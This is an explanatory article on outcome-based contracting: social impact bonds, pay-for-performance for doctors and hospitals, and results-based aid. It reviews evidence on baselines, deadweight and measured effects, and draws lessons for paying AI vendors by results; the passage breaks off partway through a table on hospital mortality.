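# Lessons from social impact bonds and pay-for-success contracts for procuring AI

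## What does it mean to buy a result instead of a service?

An outcome contract makes some or all of the payment depend on a measured result. Most public services work differently. A city pays a charity for its staff's time, or a health insurer pays a clinic for each appointment, in the hope that people end up in work or in better health. For several decades, governments, health systems and aid donors have also tried paying for the result itself. In a social impact bond, private investors fund a service and get their money back only if it achieves agreed results. Pay-for-performance raises or lowers the income of doctors and hospitals according to measured quality or outcomes. In results-based aid, a donor pays out development money once someone has verified the results. In all of these, the body that pays is the outcome payer and the organisation that does the work is the provider.

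### Four ways to pay for one training course

Suppose a city hires a provider to train 1,000 unemployed residents for work, at a cost of about £2m. Afterwards, 400 of them find a job and keep it for 26 weeks. The cost and the numbers of people are invented, but real contracts use the 26-week test. *The Evolution of Social Outcomes Partnerships in the UK* (Anastasiu, Carter and Airoldi, 2024) lists 26 weeks of full-time employment among the payment metrics (the measured quantities that trigger payment) in British deals.

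Now suppose that 300 of those 1,000 people would have found lasting work without the course. What would have happened without the service is called the counterfactual. The course has therefore added 100 of the 400 jobs. If the city also pays for the other 300, it is paying for results that would have happened anyway, which are called deadweight.

The city could write the contract in four ways, each priced to cost £2m if all goes to plan. The bills differ when things don't go as expected.

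| The city pays for | Price | Course works: 400 in work, 300 without it | Course does nothing: 300 in work, 300 without it | Recession, course works: 300 in work, 200 without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of training | £40 × 50,000 hours | £2m | £2m | £2m |
| People trained | £2,000 each | £2m | £2m | £2m |
| People who find work | £5,000 each | £2m | £1.5m | £1.5m |
| People who find work above the counterfactual | £20,000 each | £2m | £0 | £2m |

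Paying by the hour leaves nearly all the risk with the city. If the teaching is slow or useless, the provider still bills for it. Paying per person shifts one risk to the provider, which absorbs the cost when trainees need more time than planned. It also gives the provider a reason to enroll more people and keep the course short.

Payment varies far more when it is made per job, and much of that variation has nothing to do with training. A provider whose course works as well as ever loses £500,000 in a recession, which leaves it with £1.5m, the same amount that a provider whose course does nothing receives in an ordinary year.

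Under the fourth contract, the provider is responsible for what it changed, and the city again bears the risk of changes in the job market. This makes it look like the best option, but someone has to estimate the number 300 because nobody can observe it. Many of the problems with outcome contracts start with that estimate.

Real contracts often mix these methods. Social Finance (2024), a non-profit that arranges such deals, says that up to 100% of the provider's pay can depend on outcomes. The rest may pay for delivering the service or for intermediate steps such as completing a course, according to guidance from the Government Outcomes Lab, a research centre at the University of Oxford. Other contracts name the desired outcomes but pay a flat fee whether or not they are achieved. The Government Outcomes Lab's *Frequently asked questions* also classes these as outcomes-based contracting,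 but they allocate risk the same way as an hourly contract because no payment depends on the result.

### The formula, and three ways to set a baseline

The basic arithmetic is short:

payment = price per result × (measured results − baseline)

The baseline is the number of results that the contract assumes would have happened anyway, and that assumption can be wrong. For 400 jobs and a baseline of 300, the city pays £20,000 × (400 − 300) = £2m. If the baseline were zero, the city would pay for every job.

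Instead of subtracting a baseline, some outcome payers publish a rate card, which sets a fixed price for each kind of outcome. A careful payer can still allow for deadweight by lowering the price. If it expects the course to be responsible for only a quarter of the jobs, it can pay £5,000 for every job instead of £20,000 for each extra job. The rate card's price then includes a forecast of the baseline, and the two contracts cost the same as long as that forecast holds.

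The cheapest explicit baseline is a historical rate. The city looks up how many similar residents found work in earlier years and writes that figure into the contract, so everyone knows the target when they sign. But the job market can change after that. In the recession above, 300 trainees find work, the historical baseline is also 300, and the provider earns nothing for a course that added 100 jobs. In a boom where 400 would have found work without the course, the provider earns £2m for a course that added none.

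A matched group deals with this by measuring the baseline at the same time as the results. An analyst finds people outside the programme who resemble the trainees in age, work history, qualifications and location, and counts how many of them get jobs over the same months. A recession or boom affects both groups. But the analyst can't match people on traits the records leave out. People who sign up for a course may be keener to work than people who don't, and the course will then get credit for jobs they would have found anyway.

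A randomised control group removes that problem. A lottery decides which eligible applicants get a place, so any difference in results between those who got one and those who didn't, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the course. The lottery requires more applicants than places, and someone has to turn the rest away.

A large chance error also remains. With 1,000 people in each group, the estimate of 100 extra jobs has a 95% margin of error of about 42 jobs either way, or more than £800,000 on a £2m contract. With 500 in each group, the margin is about 29 jobs on an expected 50. The Brookings Institution's *Impact Bonds Snapshot May 2025* (2025) reports that over half of impact bonds serve 500 people or fewer. So provider and payer can both have honest reasons to prefer a cruder baseline that they can forecast.

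### Who pays whom in a social impact bond

A provider paid only for results must spend, say, £2m before it receives any income, and it may never receive any. A large company can bear that risk, but a small charity usually can't. A social impact bond brings in an investor to cover the costs. The Government Outcomes Lab defines the model by payment for measurable outcomes and up-front finance from a third party whose repayment depends on those outcomes. Americans call it "pay for success", Australians call it a "social benefit bond", and the British government has preferred "social outcomes partnership" since 2023.

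The money and the duties move roughly in this order:

1. The outcome payer, usually a government body, chooses the group to help, the payment metric and the price. It may also cap the total.
2. An intermediary assembles the deal. Outes Velarde, Chauhan and colleagues (2024), in *INDIGO Impact Bond Insights*, separate four jobs that go under this one name: consultant on the business case, manager of the investors' fund, monitor of the provider's performance, and "special purpose vehicle", a company that exists to hold the contract.
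3. Investors put up the working capital. They include charities, foundations, pension funds and banks, and most want some social good along with their return.
4. The provider spends that capital on the service, and can change its methods as it goes.
5. An evaluator checks the results. Fraser, Tan and colleagues (2016), in *Narratives of Promise, Narratives of Caution*, note that a contract can require an independent evaluator who compares the people served with a control population. It need not.
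6. The outcome payer pays for the results achieved. Investors recover their capital, sometimes with a return on top. If results fall short, they lose some or all of it.

The name "social impact bond" is misleading because a bond normally promises its holder a fixed return, whereas the return here depends on how the project turns out. Fraser and colleagues compare this to equity. According to the Government Outcomes Lab, the outcome payer may sign a contract with the provider, the investor, an intermediary or all three. How much risk stays with the provider depends on the terms of the contract.

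Investors in these projects lend money for the service rather than pay for it. In the Life Chances Fund, a British government programme that supported 29 projects from 2016 to 2025, investors put in £27.4m, while central government and local commissioners paid £125.8m for outcomes (Anastasiu, Carter and Airoldi, 2026, *Transforming Public Services*). Investors therefore put in about 22p for each pound of public money, probably because early outcome payments can fund later work, which keeps the sum at risk at any moment much smaller than the total bill.

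### Pay-for-performance and results-based aid

Pay-for-performance schemes seldom need an investor, because the doctors and hospitals in them already have an income and only part of it depends on their results. That part has ranged from around 2% of certain Medicare payments to American hospitals to roughly a quarter of a British family practice's income in the first years after 2004. A hospital that misses its targets still keeps most of its income, whereas a training charity with a fully contingent contract and no investor can't pay its staff.

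Results-based aid goes to a government, or to a provider working in a poorer country. The World Bank defines results-based financing as any programme that rewards individuals or institutions after "agreed-upon results are achieved and verified" (quoted in MicroSave Consulting's *A Primer on Impact Bonds*, 2021). The recipient generally funds the work from its own budget and is paid afterwards. Even when the donor's whole payment depends on results, it may be a small part of what a ministry spends, so the share of income at stake can be large or trivial depending on the recipient. If the parties add private investors, the deal becomes a development impact bond, with a donor as outcome payer. The Brookings Institution counted 19 of these among 259 impact bonds.

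### The case for and against

Supporters argue that a contract that fixes only the outcome lets the provider choose the method. The provider can drop what isn't working partway through without asking permission, and can treat two clients differently. Supporters also argue that because the public pays less, or nothing, for a programme that fails, a government can try things it would not risk funding directly. Some expect savings to cover the payments, since a person in work claims fewer benefits. Because payment depends on measured outcomes, someone has to collect the data, which supporters expect to improve accountability and day-to-day management.

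Each of these has a weakness. The Government Outcomes Lab concedes in its guide that an investor who wants to be repaid may insist on a proven method, which leaves the freedom unused. Investors also want compensation for risk, and Fraser and colleagues report the worry that governments will attract them with overly generous terms. Fraser and colleagues also describe the savings as "actual or hypothetical", which is fair, because the city in the example saves nothing on the 300 people who would have found work anyway.

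Collecting data costs money and takes attention. People involved in these partnerships told a Government Outcomes Lab survey about diverted time and resources more often than any other drawback. Every outcome contract has some assessment cost, which is the cost of defining, measuring, verifying and disputing results. Critics add that payment per success tempts providers to favour people who were already likely to succeed, and to focus on improving the figures instead of the service.

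For years there was hardly any evidence for either side. Fraser and colleagues reviewed 101 academic and other publications on social impact bonds in high-income countries and found only one quantitative study of outcomes. Optimistic accounts dominated the reports from governments, consultancies and intermediaries, some of which are paid to arrange these deals, while cautious accounts were more common in academic journals.

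Both supporters and critics of outcome-based contracts still make confident claims. Better Society Capital's *Social Outcomes Partnerships & The Better Futures Fund*, a page from a British social investor active in this market, puts the return at nearly £9 of public value for every £1 spent. The Centre for Public Impact, a non-profit that works on government reform, says that outcome-based contracting "doesn't produce good outcomes in real life". The first claim depends heavily on what would have happened without the contracts. If three in four people who found jobs would have found them anyway, the contracts can't be credited with three quarters of the value of those jobs. The second claim lumps together quite different kinds of contracts.

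Carter, FitzGerald and colleagues (2018), in *Building the tools for public services to secure better outcomes*, think "do they work?" is an unhelpful question because a social impact bond combines several ingredients, some of which may help and others not. A training course that succeeds under an outcome contract might have succeeded equally well on a grant. To tell whether the contract made the difference, one needs to compare the results with those of the same service paid for in the ordinary way, and the Government Outcomes Lab calls this one of the hardest questions to answer.

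### The size of the field

Social impact bonds are the easiest outcome contracts to count, because the Government Outcomes Lab keeps a public dataset of them. It now lists over 300 projects in at least 42 countries, starting with one at Peterborough prison in England in 2010. Of the 296 projects listed in July 2024, Outes Velarde and colleagues found that 99 were in the United Kingdom and 28 in the United States. Employment and training was the largest sector, with 83. The projects had raised more than $760m up front and reached 2.5 million people, though the second figure combines actual numbers for finished projects with targets for those still running. The Brookings Institution, using its own database, put the money raised up front at $524m for 259 bonds in May 2025.

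By either count, the field is still small after fourteen or fifteen years of international enthusiasm, but it may be about to grow. Britain's Better Futures Fund has £500m to spend on outcomes for up to 200,000 children and young people in England over ten years, according to Social Investment Business' *Better Futures Fund Round 1 Application Form Guidance and Questions* (2026), compared with £70m for the Life Chances Fund. In the United States, the Treasury published a new pay-for-results funding notice on 12 November 2026. Only governments may apply, and projects must find non-federal money for their initial costs, according to Nonprofit Brief's *Treasury Offers Pay-for-Results Funding Through Government Partners* (2026). Covering those costs is the investors' role in such projects.

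Buyers of AI have become interested in paying for results because some vendors now charge for each customer conversation their software resolves, and because Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, has begun to pay technology companies based on savings and patient outcomes. A buyer who can't tell beforehand whether a system will do the job would rather pay once it has. The same reason drew the city to its third and fourth contracts.

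## Did social impact bonds improve people's lives?

The training course in the earlier example added 100 jobs. To learn how many were due to the outcome contract, the city would need another group whose training it bought by the hour. If the hourly course also added 100 jobs, paying for results made no difference, but if it added only 70, the outcome contract accounted for the other 30.

Few evaluations of British social impact bonds have measured their effect on people's lives. Fox and Morris (2021), in *Evaluating outcome-based payment programmes*, found 46 papers evaluating these bonds and other payment-by-results programmes. Of these, 37 were mainly process evaluations, which describe how a programme ran. Only eight estimated an effect on the people served, and none of the eight used random assignment. Most evaluators also didn't separate the effect of the service from the effect of its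 contract.

Fox and Morris suspect that the reasons for this were partly political. Government departments commissioned nearly all the payment-by-results evaluations, and often wrote tenders that directed researchers to study the programme rather than wider questions, such as whether paying by results had helped. There is also a practical obstacle, because many bonds pay for a service that is new to the area, so there is no conventionally funded version to compare it with.

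### Peterborough

In 2010, 17 investors committed £5m to the first social impact bond. It funded the One Service, a programme for men leaving Peterborough prison after sentences of under a year. Caseworkers and volunteers helped them for up to 12 months with whatever they needed, often with housing, debt or addiction. Joining was voluntary, but the assessors counted every eligible man released, whether or not he joined, so the provider couldn't improve its results by enrolling only the men least likely to reoffend.

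The Ministry of Justice's *Social Impact Bond Payment by Results Pilot at HMP Peterborough* sets out two thresholds for paying investors. They would receive an early payment if reconvictions fell by at least 10% in any one cohort of about 1,000 men. Otherwise, they would be paid at the end if reconvictions fell by at least 7.5% across all cohorts. The assessors measured both reductions against matched prisoners released elsewhere.

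Next City reported 142 reconvictions per 100 men in the first cohort of the Peterborough social impact bond, against 155 in the comparison group. That 8.4% reduction was too small to trigger the early payment, as was the second cohort's 9.7%. The combined reduction of 9.0% was large enough for investors to be paid. Barrow Cadbury Trust, one of the 17 investors, reported in *Peterborough Social Impact Bond shown to cut reoffending and make investor returns* (2017) that investors got their capital back plus just over 3% a year.

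The estimates are less precise than they look. Anders and Dorsett reviewed the method for the ministry and couldn't reproduce the first cohort's estimated reduction of 8.4%. They got 2.6%. Some men left another prison, reoffended and later left Peterborough within the same period. In *HMP Peterborough Social Impact Bond*, Dorsett (2017) found that counting these men by their first release, instead of as Peterborough cases, raised the second cohort's estimated reduction from 6.7% to 12.7%. Dorsett used a slightly different set of comparison prisons, so these figures can't replace the official ones, and the gap between them could be due to chance.

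Dorsett's 95% confidence interval for the first cohort ran from about 17% fewer reconvictions to 3% more. Pooling two cohorts of that size would leave a margin of error of roughly seven points either way. If the matching was sound, a 9% reduction is probably real, but the margin is too wide to show whether the true reduction met the 7.5% threshold for paying investors.

The bond ended early because a national probation reform introduced supervision for all short-sentence prisoners. A third cohort received the One Service from July 2014 to July 2015, with the ministry paying a fee instead. This cohort could have provided the missing comparison between two ways of funding the same work, but the reform had also changed what happened to men leaving every other prison, and nobody published an estimate of the service's effect on the cohort. According to the ministry's final evaluation, quoted in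 Pioneers Post's *Peterborough social impact bond investors see 3% interest* (2017), no comparison site ran a similar service with different funding. The reform put £3bn of probation services under payment-by-results contracts, and Fox and Morris knew of no evaluation of it.

### Three randomised trials in the United States

American bonds have produced stronger evidence about services. Denver offered permanent housing and support to people with long records of homelessness and arrest. A lottery allocated the places, and the Urban Institute, a research organisation, followed 363 people who were offered a place and 361 who weren't. Cunningham and colleagues reported in 2021 that, over three years, those offered housing had 40% fewer arrests and spent 27% fewer days in jail than the others. Of the people who moved in, 86% were still in stable housing after one year and 77% after three, according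 to Affordable Housing Finance's *Denver Program Shows the Power of Supportive Housing*.

Investors put in $8.6m and got back $9.6m, a gain of about 12% over the whole deal. Pagosa Daily Post's *Denver Housing Program So Successful, Federal Government Offers Millions to Expand It* reports that the city paid $4.5m of the $9.6m for time spent in housing and $5.1m for reduced time in jail. The jail payment depended on the comparison with the control group, but the city didn't reduce the housing payment to account for people who would have found a home anyway.

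Denver estimated that lower spending on jail, detox and other emergency care offset more than half of the annual cost per person, according to the Pagosa Daily Post. That would leave a net cost to the public, although Pew's *How Denver Tackled Homelessness While Saving Money* attributes the investors' return to savings on emergency services. The investors' $8.6m covered only part of the budget. Government vouchers paid for the housing, and Medicaid, the public insurer for people on low incomes, paid for some of the care.

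A trial in Santa Clara County, California, found less change outside housing. Project Welcome Home offered supportive housing to chronically homeless people who were heavy users of hospitals, jails and other public services. Raven, Niedzwiecki and Kushel (2020, *Health Services Research*) randomly assigned 423 of them to the programme or to usual services. In the programme group, 86% received housing, compared with 36% of the usual-services group. The programme group also made 38% fewer psychiatric emergency visits and used shelters much less, but the trial found no difference in total emergency visits, hospital admissions or jail stays.

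Investors and foundations had put up about $6.9m, and their repayment depended on how long tenants stayed housed, not on the trial's findings about hospitals and jails. In this case, paying for each tenancy rewarded a real benefit. But the payments were not adjusted for the 36% of the control group who found housing without the programme, so some of the money probably paid for tenancies that would have happened anyway.

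South Carolina's bond paid for the Nurse-Family Partnership, which had one of the best research records in American social policy. Nurses in the programme visit first-time mothers on low incomes from pregnancy until the child turns two, and randomised trials going back to the 1970s had found benefits for mothers and children. Philanthropic funders contributed $17m to the state's project, and Medicaid contributed about $13m. McConnell and colleagues (2022, *JAMA*) randomised 5,670 women, assigning two thirds to the programme.

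The trial's researchers counted births that were premature, underweight or small for their stage of pregnancy, along with deaths around the time of birth. One or more of these affected 26.9% of births in the programme group and 26.1% in the control group. After adjustment, the rate in the programme group was half a percentage point higher, with a 95% interval from 2.1 points lower to 3.1 points higher. A large benefit for birth outcomes is therefore unlikely, though the trial was also designed to follow later outcomes, including the spacing of births and injuries to children. The funders had agreed to put any success payments back into the service, so they would not profit.

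The three trials compared people who were offered a service with people who got the usual help. None had a group that received the same service funded by a grant, so the arrests prevented in Denver are evidence for supportive housing but don't show whether the bond made it work better.

### Kirklees before and after its bond

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Kirklees, a district in northern England that pays charities to help people at risk of losing their homes. Until September 2019, the council paid them monthly in advance for hours of support. It then signed an outcome contract with the Kirklees Better Outcomes Partnership, one of the 29 contracts backed by the Life Chances Fund. The partnership, a company owned by the fund manager Bridges Outcomes Partnerships, hired largely the same charities.

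Patouna and De Gruyter's *Labour Market Evaluation Pilot Fund* linked clients' records to government data on jobs and benefits. It matched 721 people who joined from 19 July 2021, when the new approach was fully established, with a pool of 1,639 earlier clients. It repeated the analysis with a starting date of 1 March, when all the charities were using the new approach.

| Difference from matched earlier clients | Joined from July 2021 | Joined from March 2021 |
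|---|---|---|
| Kept a job or started one within six months | +3.0 points | +2.1 points |
| Any work in the first year | +5 points | +2.8 points (not significant) |
| Any work in the second year | +6 points | +3.4 points (not significant) |
| Six months' continuous work | +5 points | +0.9 points (not significant) |
| Earnings in the second year | +£402 (not significant) | −£50 (not significant) |
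| At least 12 months without Universal Credit housing support | +10 points | +9 points |

The fall in claims for housing support through Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, remains after the change of date, but most of the employment gains disappear. Even the housing result should be interpreted cautiously, because the government was moving people from the older Housing Benefit to Universal Credit during these years, and Patouna and De Gruyter found no significant change in Housing Benefit claims.

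The makeup of the comparison group matters more, because it included everyone who joined between September 2019 and July 2021, after the outcome contract had started. Judging from the sample counts, that was about 1,000 of the 1,639. So for most of the sample, the study compares an outcome contract's early clients with its later ones. It may be good evidence for the new support model, which let clients set their own goals and put no fixed limit on the help they received, but it is much weaker evidence about paying for results.

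De Gruyter, Patouna and Carter (2026), in *Alternate Strategies for Incomplete Public Contracting*, use what appears to be the same sample and describe all 1,639 as clients of the old fee-for-service contract. They find that 38.2% of the later group had some work within two years, compared with 32.0% of matched earlier clients, and that 26.9% stayed off all housing benefits for 18 months, compared with 20.8%. They conclude that the outcome contract was cheaper and more effective, but warn that the recovery from the pandemic may explain part of the employment gain.

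Their cost figures are £3,236 per participant under the outcome contract and £4,856 before it. The lower figure divides the total by 7,185 placements, which include people referred more than once. Patouna and De Gruyter put the number of individuals at 5,937, which would raise the cost to about £3,900 per person. If the older figure counts individuals, the saving shrinks from a third to a fifth. The paper also reports a saving of £12 for each additional person who stayed off housing benefits, but its own inputs, £1,620 less per participant and about six more successes per 100, imply roughly £26,000.

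The new contract in Kirklees changed more than the payment terms. It ran for five years instead of a maximum of two, and it introduced a single referral hub, a shared data system and money that caseworkers could spend without asking permission. Annual spending rose from between £3.4m and £4.4m to about £6m. The charities were never paid by results. The partnership covered their full costs and carried the outcome risk, so any effect of the incentive had to come through the partnership's management.

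*The Kirklees Better Outcomes Partnership* (Rosenbach, Carter and colleagues, 2025) reports a five-year study of how the partnership worked. De Gruyter and colleagues draw on that research to argue that the partnership monitored the charities more actively, helped those that were struggling and got them to learn from one another. However, a council could hire a good manager and build a data system under an ordinary contract. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Labour Market Evaluation Pilot Fund* summary calls the Kirklees results "robust evidence" on the potential of outcomes-based commissioning, which is too strong for a comparison with this control group.

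Evidence from the wider funds doesn't settle whether the bonds improved people's lives either. In the report by Anastasiu and colleagues, the government says that the Life Chances Fund engaged more than 50,000 people and showed that these partnerships deliver results. But counting the people reached, or the outcomes paid for, doesn't show what would have happened without the fund. The National Lottery Community Fund's *Commissioning Better Outcomes Independent Evaluation* (2025), on another British programme, also finds that such contracts can deliver strong results, but calls for simpler and more flexible designs.

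A 2025 meta-analysis by Bel, Espaillat and Esteve is the broadest test of the contract itself. It pooled studies of performance-based contracting across public services. De Gruyter and colleagues report that the average effect was positive but small and not statistically significant, and that it was weaker in complex human services. Most social impact bonds pay for such services, so a buyer has little reason to expect a large gain from the contract alone.

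### Proven services and new ones

Supporters have also argued that bonds help indirectly, by spreading practices that work or by paying for new ones. These aims conflict, since a new service lacks the track record that cautious investors look for. Fox and Morris report that most British bonds expanded services that already had evidence behind them and seldom led to new ones.

Bonds in the English NHS and social care funded both previously tested programmes and new services. In Manchester, investors backed an intensive form of foster care for troubled teenagers that had done well in American randomised trials. An English study of the same approach, combining a small randomised trial with a larger observational comparison, had found no overall benefit over usual care. In Worcestershire, a bond paid for a new service for lonely older people, and evaluators credited it with putting figures on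 the costs of loneliness and the benefits of reducing it. Those figures gave other councils a better case for spending money on loneliness, whether or not the service worked.

Tan and colleagues, who evaluated the health and social care bonds for the government, described new information systems and cost-benefit models built to support the payments. But Fox and Morris note that the thresholds and prices could rarely be reused in other bonds. The evaluation team also studied similar services with ordinary funding, and did not establish that bond finance produced better outcomes. The projects were most clearly new in their measurement and management, and South Carolina's null result suggests that a service can be well proven in one setting and add little in another.

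### What a success rate counts

A social impact bond is usually considered a success if it hits its targets and investors are repaid. Fox and Morris found that every British bond that had paid out by then had done so based on performance targets, and that only Peterborough used an impact evaluation. For one bond that found adoptive families for hard-to-place children, the Cabinet Office assumed zero deadweight, meaning that none of the children would have been adopted otherwise. That assumption may be nearly right for such children, but nobody tested it.

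In the training course example, whether the contract succeeds depends heavily on where the target is set. If the course has no effect, about 300 of the 1,000 trainees will find work anyway, give or take some chance variation, so the course will meet a target of 280 more than nine times in ten. If the course adds 100 jobs but the target is 420, it will fail about nine times in ten. Ranking contracts by how often they met their targets would therefore place the useless course far above the effective one.

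In practice, governments and investors negotiate a bond's targets, and both have reason to choose reachable ones. Investors won't sign unless they expect to be repaid, and a government that has announced a new kind of finance doesn't want an early failure. Deals with harder targets may never be signed. Critics of a preschool bond in Utah argued that its near-perfect results reflected a poor forecast of how many children would have needed special education. But Price and Bank report that investors in a bond at New York's Rikers Island jail lost money when results fell short of the targets.

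Even with a proper comparison group, the choice of threshold can determine whether a social impact bond counts as a success. The world's first, in Peterborough, reduced reconvictions by 9.0% and counted as a success because the threshold for the whole pilot was 7.5%. The same result would have counted as a failure under the 10% threshold that the ministry used for single cohorts.

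## Did paying doctors and hospitals for performance improve health?

Most social impact bonds had no conventionally funded version to compare them with, but researchers can compare similar health care with and without payment for performance. Doctors and hospitals were treating the same illnesses long before anyone offered them bonuses, and many were never offered any. These comparisons can also include millions of patients, whereas the bond trials had hundreds or a few thousand participants.

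A health scheme usually pays for several kinds of result. For a patient with high blood pressure, it might pay the doctor for taking a reading (a process) or for getting the reading below a target (an intermediate outcome). The patient wants to avoid a stroke, but strokes and deaths are rare in any one practice and depend on much besides the doctor. Most schemes therefore pay mainly for processes and intermediate outcomes, and rely on medical research that links these to health.

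### A quarter of a family practice's income

The biggest experiment began in April 2004, when the UK introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework and tied 20–25% of family practices' income to it. According to *Testing the Incentive Power of Pay for Performance* (Irshad, Janko and Koshy, 2013), the first version had 146 indicators covering ten chronic diseases, the organisation of the practice and patients' experience.

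A practice earns money for each point it scores on an indicator. On a typical clinical indicator, its points depend on the share of its patients with a disease who have had a particular check or treatment, or whose latest reading meets a target. The sums varied widely by disease. In 2005 an average practice could earn up to £15,125 from 15 indicators on heart disease and heart failure, but only £1,500 from two on cancer (Ryan, Krinsky and colleagues, 2016, *Long-term evidence for the effect of pay-for-performance in primary care*).

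Practices soon collected nearly 97% of the points available. A score that high could mean excellent care or easy targets, and it doesn't show how practices would have performed without the payments. Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, reviewed 30 studies and used 11 of them to estimate that performance. They extended each indicator's earlier trend and measured how far actual performance differed from it. The table gives the median difference in percentage points.

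| Type of indicator | One year after payment began | Three years after payment began | Three years after payment ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple process, such as measuring blood pressure | +5.8 | +0.6 | −18.0 |
| Complex process, such as screening diabetics' eyes | +24.3 | +10.1 | −46.1 |
| Intermediate outcome, such as controlled blood pressure | +2.6 | −0.7 | −12.7 |
| Treatment, such as flu vaccination | +3.8 | +3.2 | −2.8 |

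Across all indicators, the gain was 6.1 points after one year and 0.7 after three. Payment seems to have brought forward many improvements that would have happened anyway. The three-year figures may understate the gain, because performance can't keep rising at its old rate as it approaches 100%. Ho and colleagues dropped indicators whose predicted score passed 100%, but improvement slows well before that point.

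The columns cover different sets of indicators, so the much larger losses in the last column can't be compared directly with the gains. Where the reviewers had matching indicators for both, the median gain was 1.4 points after three years of payment, and the median loss was 3.9 points three years after payment ended.

### Deaths in the UK and in a "synthetic UK"

Ryan and colleagues examined whether the scheme reduced deaths. It had started everywhere in the UK at once, which left no British control group, so they built a "synthetic UK" from 27 rich countries without large-scale pay-for-performance. They chose a weighted mix of these countries whose death rates before 2004 had followed the UK's almost exactly. Ireland made up a quarter of the mix, and the United States and Australia about a sixth each.

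The study then compared deaths before the age of 75 from diseases that the scheme targeted, including heart disease, stroke, diabetes and chronic lung disease. From 2004 to 2010, the scheme's estimated effect was 3.7 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people, with a 95% interval from 8.2 fewer to 0.8 more. The UK rate had averaged about 121, so this is a fall of around 3% that could be due to chance.

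A simpler comparison with all 27 countries gave a much larger estimated reduction, 12.8 deaths per 100,000, which was highly statistically significant. But before the scheme began, British death rates from these diseases were already falling by about 1.5 per 100,000 a year more than the other countries' rates. The midpoints of the before and after periods are eight and a half years apart, so that trend alone would have produced a gap of about 12.7.

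The scheme may still have saved lives, given the study's results. Ryan and colleagues also report an interval calculated by a second method, which runs from 23 fewer deaths to 16 more. If the central estimate is right, the scheme prevented about 2,000 deaths a year among roughly 55 million people under 75. Incentive payments came to £5.86bn over the first seven years, which on that estimate is roughly £400,000 for each death prevented. This excludes administration costs and any benefits to people who would have survived anyway.

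Other evidence is mixed. The University of Manchester's *Can performance pay in primary care reduce mortality* (2015) reports that a study of practices across England found no association between higher scores and lower death rates from the main conditions in the scheme. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which emergency admissions for conditions covered by the scheme had fallen by about 8% relative to other admissions by the third year. That would benefit patients, though other policies were changing at the same time.

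### What happened when the payments stopped

In 2014 England stopped paying for a group of indicators, which gave researchers a second way to test the scheme. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) followed 2,819 practices with more than 20 million patients and compared 12 indicators that had lost their payments with six that had kept them. Recorded performance on all 12 fell within a year, while the other six hardly changed.

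The largest fall was in the share of patients with high blood pressure whose records showed lifestyle advice, which dropped by 62 percentage points. Some doctors probably stopped giving the advice, but others may have kept giving it without recording it. Laboratory tests are better evidence of changes in care because their results enter the record automatically. Thyroid testing in patients with an underactive thyroid fell by 12 points, and cholesterol control in heart patients fell by 11. So the payments had probably bought some real care along with a lot of record-keeping.

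Scotland abolished the whole scheme in 2016, while England kept it. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 indicators in the two countries. After three years, Scotland had fallen behind England by 40 percentage points on recorded care plans for people with serious mental illness, 23 on foot checks for diabetics and 14 on blood pressure control in people with hypertension. The gap was only 5 points on the loosest of three blood sugar targets for diabetics, and there was no significant difference in flu vaccination.

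Under the scheme's rules, a patient with no blood pressure reading counts as having uncontrolled blood pressure. Some of the 14-point fall may therefore come from patients whose blood pressure was controlled but whose doctors no longer measured or recorded it. The smaller change for blood sugar fits this explanation, since those results come from a laboratory. Neither study of withdrawal measured strokes or deaths.

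The falls also leave the payer with a difficult choice. Ho and colleagues describe a government that came to feel locked into paying for quality that was no longer improving, but recorded quality dropped when the government stopped paying.

### Bonuses for hospitals

Medicare tested hospital bonuses from 2003 to 2009 in the Premier Hospital Quality Incentive Demonstration. Hospitals in the top tenth for performance earned an extra 2% of their Medicare payments, and those in the next tenth earned 1%. Most of the roughly three dozen measures tracked processes, such as giving heart attack patients a beta-blocker, but the scheme also rewarded low death rates after heart attacks and bypass surgery.

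*The Long-Term Effect of Premier Pay for Performance on Patient Outcomes* (Jha et al., 2012) compared the 252 hospitals in the scheme with 3,363 that published their results but received no bonuses. It covered more than six million patients with a heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia or bypass surgery. At the start, 12.3% of patients in the Premier hospitals and 12.4% in the others died within 30 days. Six years later, the figures were 11.8% and 11.7%. Death rates fell much further in hospitals that began with high rates, from around 15% to just over 13%, whether or not the hospitals were in the scheme.

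Premier, the hospital alliance behind the project, had estimated that the project saved 8,500 heart attack patients over five years, according to KFF Health News' *Effort To Pay Hospitals Based On Quality Didn’t Cut Death Rates*. Deaths fell in its hospitals, but they fell about as fast elsewhere, so it seems most of those 8,500 patients would have survived anyway. A Premier executive replied that the project had aimed to improve processes and had done so. Irshad and colleagues note that even those gains had mostly disappeared after five years. They add that the hospitals had volunteered, and that 90% of them were private non-profits, compared with 61% of the others.

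By the time Jha and colleagues published, Congress had ordered a national version. That program, Hospital Value-Based Purchasing, holds back a share of hospitals' Medicare payments, 1% at first and later 2%, and redistributes the money according to their scores. In the first year, measures of care processes made up 70% of the score and patients' ratings made up the rest. The score included deaths from the second year on.

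*Study: Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program Falls Short of Goals*, by Laurel Thomas, describes a University of Michigan evaluation of the program's first four years. The researchers compared hospitals in the program with Critical Access Hospitals, which are small, mostly rural and outside the program. Process scores rose by 0.08 standard deviations more in the hospitals with incentives than in the control group, and patients' ratings rose by 0.09 standard deviations less. Neither difference was significant.

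Long, Poyer and colleagues (2017), in *Hospital Quality and Hospital Value-Based Purchasing*, objected to the control group because Critical Access Hospitals transfer 29% of their patients, compared with 11% at other hospitals, which therefore treat more complex cases. Some analyses also had as few as 31 control hospitals. But studies that didn't use this control group reached similar conclusions. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that most quality trends did not shift noticeably after the scheme began. *Combined impact of Medicare’s hospital pay for performance programs* (2022) examined this scheme and two others in 14 states and found no consistent improvement.

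Supporters' best evidence comes from north-west England, which adapted the Premier scheme in October 2008 under the name Advancing Quality. The bonuses were larger, at 4% for the top quarter of hospitals and 2% for the next quarter, and hospitals passed them to the clinical teams that earned them. *Reduced mortality with hospital pay for performance in England* (2012) reports a clinically significant fall in deaths over the first 18 months. The table shows this result alongside the American ones.

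| Scheme and condition | Effect on deaths, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Premier, four conditions (difference after six years) | +0.08 | −0.30 to +0.46 |
| Value-Based Purchasing, heart attack | −0.28 | −1.72 to +1.15 |
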